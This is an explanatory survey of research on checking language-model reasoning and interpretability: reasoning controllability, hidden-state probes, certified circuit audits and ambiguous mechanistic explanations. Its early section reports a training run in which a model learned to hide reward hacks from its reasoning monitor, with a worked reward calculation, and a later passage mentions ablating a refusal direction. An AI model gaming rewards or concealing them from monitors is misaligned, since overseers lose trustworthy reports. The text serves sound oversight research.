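A model's ability to control its written reasoning can go unnoticed for some time. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the three models in the physics study, scored higher on a test of this ability than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. A high score shows that a model can shape its reasoning text when asked, but it is weaker evidence about what the model does unasked.

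### Training against the check

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally trained a model to hide its *reward hacks*, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The training was supposed to penalise these hacks, but the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, says that hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. But features typical of reward hacks became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline.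 The run was small and not part of any production model.

The 61% figure is for how often certain terms appeared, and the number of hacks the model mentioned probably fell much less. If hacks increased by the same 26% as the features typical of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

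A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model takes a shortcut on a share $h$ of its problems and mentions it in a share $m$ of those cases. Each shortcut earns an extra reward $b$, and each mention costs a penalty $\lambda$. On average, shortcuts then change the reward by

$$R = h\,(b - \lambda m)$$

As long as the model takes any shortcuts, mentioning fewer of them increases the reward. Taking fewer shortcuts increases it only while the average penalty per shortcut, $\lambda m$, is larger than $b$. If $b$ is 0.3, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the model starts by mentioning 89% of its shortcuts, the average penalty is about 0.44, so training at first discourages both shortcuts and mentions. If mentions fall below 60% before the shortcuts have disappeared, taking more shortcuts increases the reward again. The highest reward comes from taking a shortcut every time and never mentioning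 it. In Google's run, about one hack in nine was already unmentioned at the start, so training had unmentioned hacks to reinforce.

Reasoning that doesn't mention a hack is then weaker evidence that the solution doesn't contain one. Suppose one solution in ten used a hack at the start of training, and honest solutions never mention one. About 1.2% of the solutions that don't mention a hack would contain one at the start, and about 5% at the end. Yeadon and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which training against a monitor produced reasoning that evaded it. Dragan and Popa give Google's accident as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

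Rewarding correct steps carries some of the same risk when the grader can make mistakes. PRO-Step's judge learned from QwQ-32B's grades, and QwQ-32B also graded the test. Some of the fall from 40.3% to 26.8% may therefore come from learning what QwQ-32B accepts, although the increase in correct answers suggests that part of the improvement is real. A grader not used in training would give a better estimate. Running the operations, as in the algebra study, makes it harder for a faulty derivation to pass as a working one. But a model could still learn to write a working derivation unrelated to how it found the answer.

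### Looking for the error in hidden states

A model's activations may contain signs of failure that its text lacks. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model just before each new step of its solutions to school maths problems. A linear classifier predicted whether the coming answer would be right with an AUC of up to 0.87 using activations from the last steps, but only about 0.63 using those from the first steps. (The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen right solution above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Such a classifier can flag a wrong answer shortly before the model gives it, but doesn't locate the error.

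Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried to find the step that ruins a solution. They defined this step by the model's chance of recovering. They cut off the reasoning after step $t$, had the model finish it several times and recorded the share of correct answers, $V_t$. The failing step is the first one at which

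$$\max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'} \le 0.1$$

If the shares after steps 0 to 5 are 0.6, 0.5, 0.05, 0.2, 0 and 0, step 4 is the failing step. The drop at step 2 doesn't count because the share rises to 0.2 at step 3. This definition can pick a different step from the physicists' rule, since it excludes false claims that the model later repairs, and a true statement that leads to a dead end could be the failing step.

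Failing steps usually come late, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, a probe trained to find the failing step did not beat this rule in any of 10 runs. Averaging five probes beat it under one of two training settings, so the activations probably contain some information about the failing step beyond the solution's length. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the only probe they tested this way did worse than the rule in all five runs.

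A separate probe that predicted whether the answer was right reached an AUC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe did worst on the failures that this method was meant to find. In the larger model, it rated 81% of the solutions that a single step had ruined as at least as likely right as wrong, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued at every point tested.

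The labels may be part of the problem, because they come from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point tested. A continuation counts as a success whenever its answer is correct, even if its argument is invalid, so the labels for the failing step can't distinguish good reasoning from lucky reasoning. For about half of the solutions, the activations recorded for the final step also came from an earlier one. Subhnil and colleagues' negative result applies to the step after which the model can no longer recover. They cite work by Alvarez and Baheri that did identify the first locally false step from the geometry of hidden states.

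## Equally accurate networks with different circuits

A researcher who has worked out how one network reaches its answers can't assume that another network with the same accuracy works the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares equally accurate networks by the size of their *circuits*. The paper uses "circuit" to mean a small set of components, such as hidden units or attention heads, that carries a variable the task depends on.

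They score a set $S$ of components with interchange interventions, swapping in its activations from a donor input during a run on a base input. The intervention succeeds if the network then gives the answer that the donor's value requires. Write $\mu_S$ for the share of successes over many pairs of inputs. The circuit size is the size of the smallest set whose success rate is above a threshold $\tau$:

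$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}$$

### Thirty networks that compute parity

Running parity is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to output the running parity of six-bit sequences. To intervene on a network, they ran it on three base bits and, separately, on three donor bits. They then replaced the base activations of the units in $S$ with the donor activations and continued the base run with three more bits.

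If the base is 100, the donor 110 and the ending 010, the donor's parity is 0 and the ending contains one 1, so a successful swap changes the output from 0 to 1. There are only 512 combinations of bits and 64 sets of units, so the researchers could calculate every success rate exactly.

All 30 networks were 100% accurate. At a threshold of 0.9, the smallest sufficient set had 2 units in ten networks, 3 in nineteen and 4 in one. Base and donor have the same parity in half of the combinations, and in those a swap that does nothing succeeds. A set can therefore pass the threshold while failing in almost a fifth of the cases where the parities differ.

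### Language models trained from different seeds

The language models had to supply the last name in sentences like "Mary and John went to a store, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The donor prompt repeats Mary's name instead of John's, which changes the answer to John. He and colleagues replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads at the last token. They tested OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. Each model has 144 heads. The table gives the highest success rate for sets of heads of each size, and the layers of the smallest set whose success rate exceeds 0.9.

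| Model | Accuracy | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 7, 8, 8 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
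| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8, 9 |

GPT-2 small clearly differs from the other five, but OpenAI also trained it with a different recipe, so the seed isn't the only possible cause. Among the five, the evidence for different circuits is weaker. Each has exactly one sufficient pair of heads at 0.9, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so these pairs may well do the same job. The circuits' sizes differ at 0.95, but all five models need two heads at 0.9 and three at 0.98.

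The size of the circuit can also change during training without a visible change in accuracy. In the model with seed 21, the best pair of heads scored 0.958 halfway through training, 0.937 to 0.944 at the next three checkpoints, and 0.963 at the end. At a threshold of 0.95, the circuit therefore grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two, while accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

A sufficient set also leaves out much of the computation. The three heads in GPT-2 small belong to a group that, according to earlier research, steers later heads away from the repeated name. The later heads, which copy the other name to the output, aren't in the set. They still copy a name after the swap, but based on the donor's information.

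### The cost of a claim

These success rates are exact only for the 2,048 pairs of prompts that the researchers used. To make a claim about all such prompts, they need a rule for deciding when they have enough evidence. They call a rule a *certificate* if it accepts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$, no matter how the network works.

Whether a certificate can succeed depends on the networks for which the claim is false. If one of them would give the same results as the real network in every allowed experiment, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, the cost depends on the false alternative that is hardest to distinguish from the real network. He and colleagues measure the difference by

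$$D^* = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the real network, $\theta'$ ranges over the networks that falsify the claim, $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on experiment $a$, and $P^a$ gives the probabilities of that experiment's possible results. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more likely a result is under $\theta$ than under $\theta'$. $D^*$ is the information per trial, in nats, against the $\theta'$ hardest to distinguish from $\theta$ when the experimenter divides the trials as well as possible.

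If $D^*$ is positive, any certificate that is sure to accept the true claim eventually needs an average of at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. At a 5% error level, the numerator is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. If each trial provides 0.01 nats, the experiment therefore needs at least about 300 interventions on average. He and colleagues also prove that an adaptive procedure approaches this minimum as $\alpha$ gets smaller, even if the experimenter knows nothing about the network beforehand.

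For the claim that some set of a given size succeeds more often than $\tau$, the formula is simple. If the best set succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$D^* = p\ln\frac{p}{\tau} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\tau}$$

With a threshold of 0.9 and a success rate of 0.95, this is 0.0167 nats, and the minimum is about 180 interventions. With a success rate of 0.91, it is 0.00057 nats, and the minimum is about 5,200. This minimum grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between the success rate and the threshold. In simulated audits, certifying that two heads suffice in the model with seed 81 took a median of 391 interventions. Certifying that three suffice in GPT-2 small took about 94,000, because its best set barely passes the threshold.

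### Same outputs, different networks

$D^*$ can be exactly zero. He et al. constructed a recurrent network of four binary units. At every update, each unit computes the parity of the other three, and the four units are correct with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The input is the starting value of unit 1, and the output is its value two updates later.

Without errors, the output would equal the input, because unit 1's final value is the parity of the other three units' values after one update. Unit 1's starting value counts three times in that parity, which is equivalent to counting once, and each other starting value counts twice and cancels. With errors, the output matches the input with probability 0.578.

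The other network is a chain in which information only moves forward. The input passes through two copying steps, each correct with probability 0.697. The output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability $0.697^2 + 0.303^2$, again 0.578. The two networks match exactly for all 16 starting states, so no number of tests of the output at this delay can distinguish them.

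The two networks still differ in *integrated information*, which is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and 0 in the chain. This quantity measures how much cutting a network into parts disrupts its causal links, using the cut that disrupts them least. It comes from a theory of consciousness, but here it is only a test quantity.

Recording one interior unit can distinguish the two networks. Suppose units 1 and 3 start on and the others off. After one update, unit 2 is usually off in the recurrent network, where it takes the parity of two active units, and usually on in the chain, where it copies unit 1. He and colleagues calculate that reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 17 trials when recording a single interior unit and about 4 when recording all four units. Testing outputs at another delay could also distinguish this pair, but for any one delay, every recurrent network of this kind has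 a feed-forward counterpart with the same outputs.

### Unrecorded units and thresholds

Recording most of the network may still not be enough to determine its integrated information. In the parity network, the units update independently given the previous state, so an unrecorded unit's reliability doesn't affect the other units until the next update. Recordings made after one update are therefore consistent with any value of that reliability. In one case, two networks with integrated information of 0 and 1.13 bits produced identical data, so a valid 95% interval had to be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, at any sample size.

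A different experiment helps. He and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in the hidden unit. With a large budget, recording the other three units after one update never revealed which network had more integrated information in 256 simulated datasets, while recording them after two updates always did. With two hidden units, even long recordings may reveal only the product of two quantities that describe their reliability. Values of 0.8 and 0.4 then look the same as 0.5 and 0.64 until the experimenter sets one of the hidden units directly.

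Researchers usually test many sets on the same batch of prompts and report the smallest one that passes a threshold, which favours sets that happened to do well on that batch. In simulations where the best set was really half a percentage point below the threshold, this method still reported a sufficient set 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

The certificate that He and colleagues recommend accounts for this search. For each candidate set, it tracks the ratio of how well the results fit success rates above the threshold to how well they fit rates at or below it. It accepts the claim when the average of these ratios reaches 20. The average starts at 1, and if no set really passes, it isn't expected to grow, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

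When the search covers 470 candidates, a single good set can bring the average to 20 by reaching a ratio of 9,400. Because evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, reaching 9,400 takes only about three times as much as reaching 20. In 3,600 simulated audits of false claims about the language models, the certificate never accepted a claim.

### Live audits

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, using the task with names, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, they searched for small candidate sets of heads and estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot study. They registered their claims and the predicted number of interventions before running the audit on new prompts.

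The audit certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89% of the 220. The other three claims all concerned a 98% threshold in the smallest model, where the most-tested sets succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time. Every certified set was again above its threshold on a separate sample of prompts.

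The success rate was high partly because the researchers registered a claim only if a set had beaten the threshold by more than 0.2 percentage points in the pilot. Most of the claims were therefore probably true to begin with. Their ability to predict the cost is more informative.

Showing that no smaller set works takes much more computation, because the audit has to rule out every smaller set. It rules out most of them quickly. At a threshold of 0.9, it rules out a pair of heads that fails on its first two prompts, since a pair that succeeds at least 90% of the time would fail both at most 1% of the time. Even so, ruling out all the pairs in a model took 110,000 to 330,000 interventions. In six of the 16 combinations, the two kinds of certificate together established the exact size of the smallest set that works. Recalling capitals takes exactly two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion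 parameters and exactly three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three models are almost perfectly accurate.

Each certificate covers one stated claim for prompts like those in the test. In the task with names, the prompts came from twelve templates, and all the swaps were at the last token. The scoring compared only two possible answers, so one model counted as 98.3% accurate on multiple choice even though the correct letter was its most likely next token on only 7% of prompts. A certificate also doesn't describe what the heads compute. These audits establish only that a few heads are enough to switch the answer, whereas the Bellman-Ford theorem and the exhaustive transition tests described earlier cover the steps of an algorithm.

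A certified claim can even be trivial. The researchers also audited the claim that removing some direction from a model's activations leaves it refusing fewer than 10% of harmful requests. In five models, removing the direction cut the refusal rate from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. They certified the same claim for SmolLM2 360M, but that model refused only 6% of the requests in the first place, so the claim would have been true without removing anything.

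### Several explanations for one network

A single network can also have more than one valid explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough to list every candidate explanation of certain kinds.

They began by looking for parts of the network that still give the right outputs when everything else is deleted, and found 85. They then listed the logic gates that each neuron could represent. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for the input 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. If activations above 0.5 count as "true", the neuron computes "or", but if the cutoff is 1.5, it computes "and". Either interpretation is possible as long as the later neurons have interpretations consistent with it. The 85 parts had an average of 536 consistent interpretations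 each.

Starting from an algorithm still produced multiple interpretations. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for computing exclusive-or and searched for groups of neurons that matched their steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of interpretations per network from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because it left fewer spare neurons.

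Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't always leave only one either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a network copies its input bit to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Each unit gives the right output with the other deleted, so there are two equally small explanations. Changing one unit at a time in the intact network rules out both. For example, if the input is 1 and the experimenter sets A to 0, the output stays at 1, so A can't be producing it alone.

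A alone also fails the interchange test. With a base of 1 and a donor of 0, replacing A leaves B at 1, and the output doesn't change. The circuit therefore has one unit if the test deletes the rest of the network and two if it swaps activations. A reported circuit size is only meaningful if the test is reported too. In the six GPT-2-size models, the smallest set of the 14 candidate heads to score above 0.9 was the only set of its size to do so. The question of which smallest set passes a threshold can therefore have a single answer, even when there are many answers to how the network works.

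It is less clear how serious the problem is in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the inputs produced different circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that these circuits were functionally interchangeable, in which case the differences matter little. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested circuits found with different analysis choices and concluded that they were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

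Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may be harmless if people only want to predict or control the network. It is an obstacle for anyone who wants to know whether a network faithfully executes one particular algorithm. The number of explanations also depends on how much detail an explanation is allowed to keep. Under the definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one.

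### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers may first need to translate the activations into new variables. They train a reversible function, called an *alignment map*, so that swapping the value of one new variable changes the output as it would in the algorithm. Like a powerful probe, the map may compute the variable itself rather than reveal one that the network computes.

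*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it if there is no limit on the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer can be set to produce any of the possible outputs. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do and convert the result into activations that produce the same answer.

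Experiments showed that training can find such maps. On the task with names, a complex map reached 100% success on language models with random weights. Linear maps came close only after the model had been trained. On another task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested where the network held its variables. This difference disappeared with the more complex maps.

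One reply is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex map failed, so it did not correspond to a general procedure in the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, and that researchers should choose the class with generalisation and prediction in mind. Its example is a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. No grouping of the network's neurons matched the expected algorithm, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal it.

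Simple maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that is −1 if the subject of a sentence is male and +1 if it is female. No other part of the model uses this neuron. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the value along that direction is −0.5 for a singular subject, and the model outputs "are" instead of "is" when the value is above zero.

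A linear map can combine the two into one variable, halfway between their directions. If the base sentence is about a man and the donor sentence about a woman, swapping this variable adds 1 to both parts. The verb direction goes from −0.5 to +0.5, and the model writes "are". The test then seems to show that the subject's gender controls the number of the verb, although the model never uses gender for this. The paper reports that linear maps also found such false features in real models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

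The circuit audits avoid this problem because they swap the outputs of whole heads, without a trained map. He and colleagues note that their certificates would work unchanged on learned combinations of activations. But a certificate only guarantees how often an intervention succeeds, so a false feature could get one as easily as a real feature. In the imagined model, swapping the gender neuron alone would expose the mistake, because the verb would stay the same. The check is harder in a real model, where the two directions are not known in advance and may not be fully separate.
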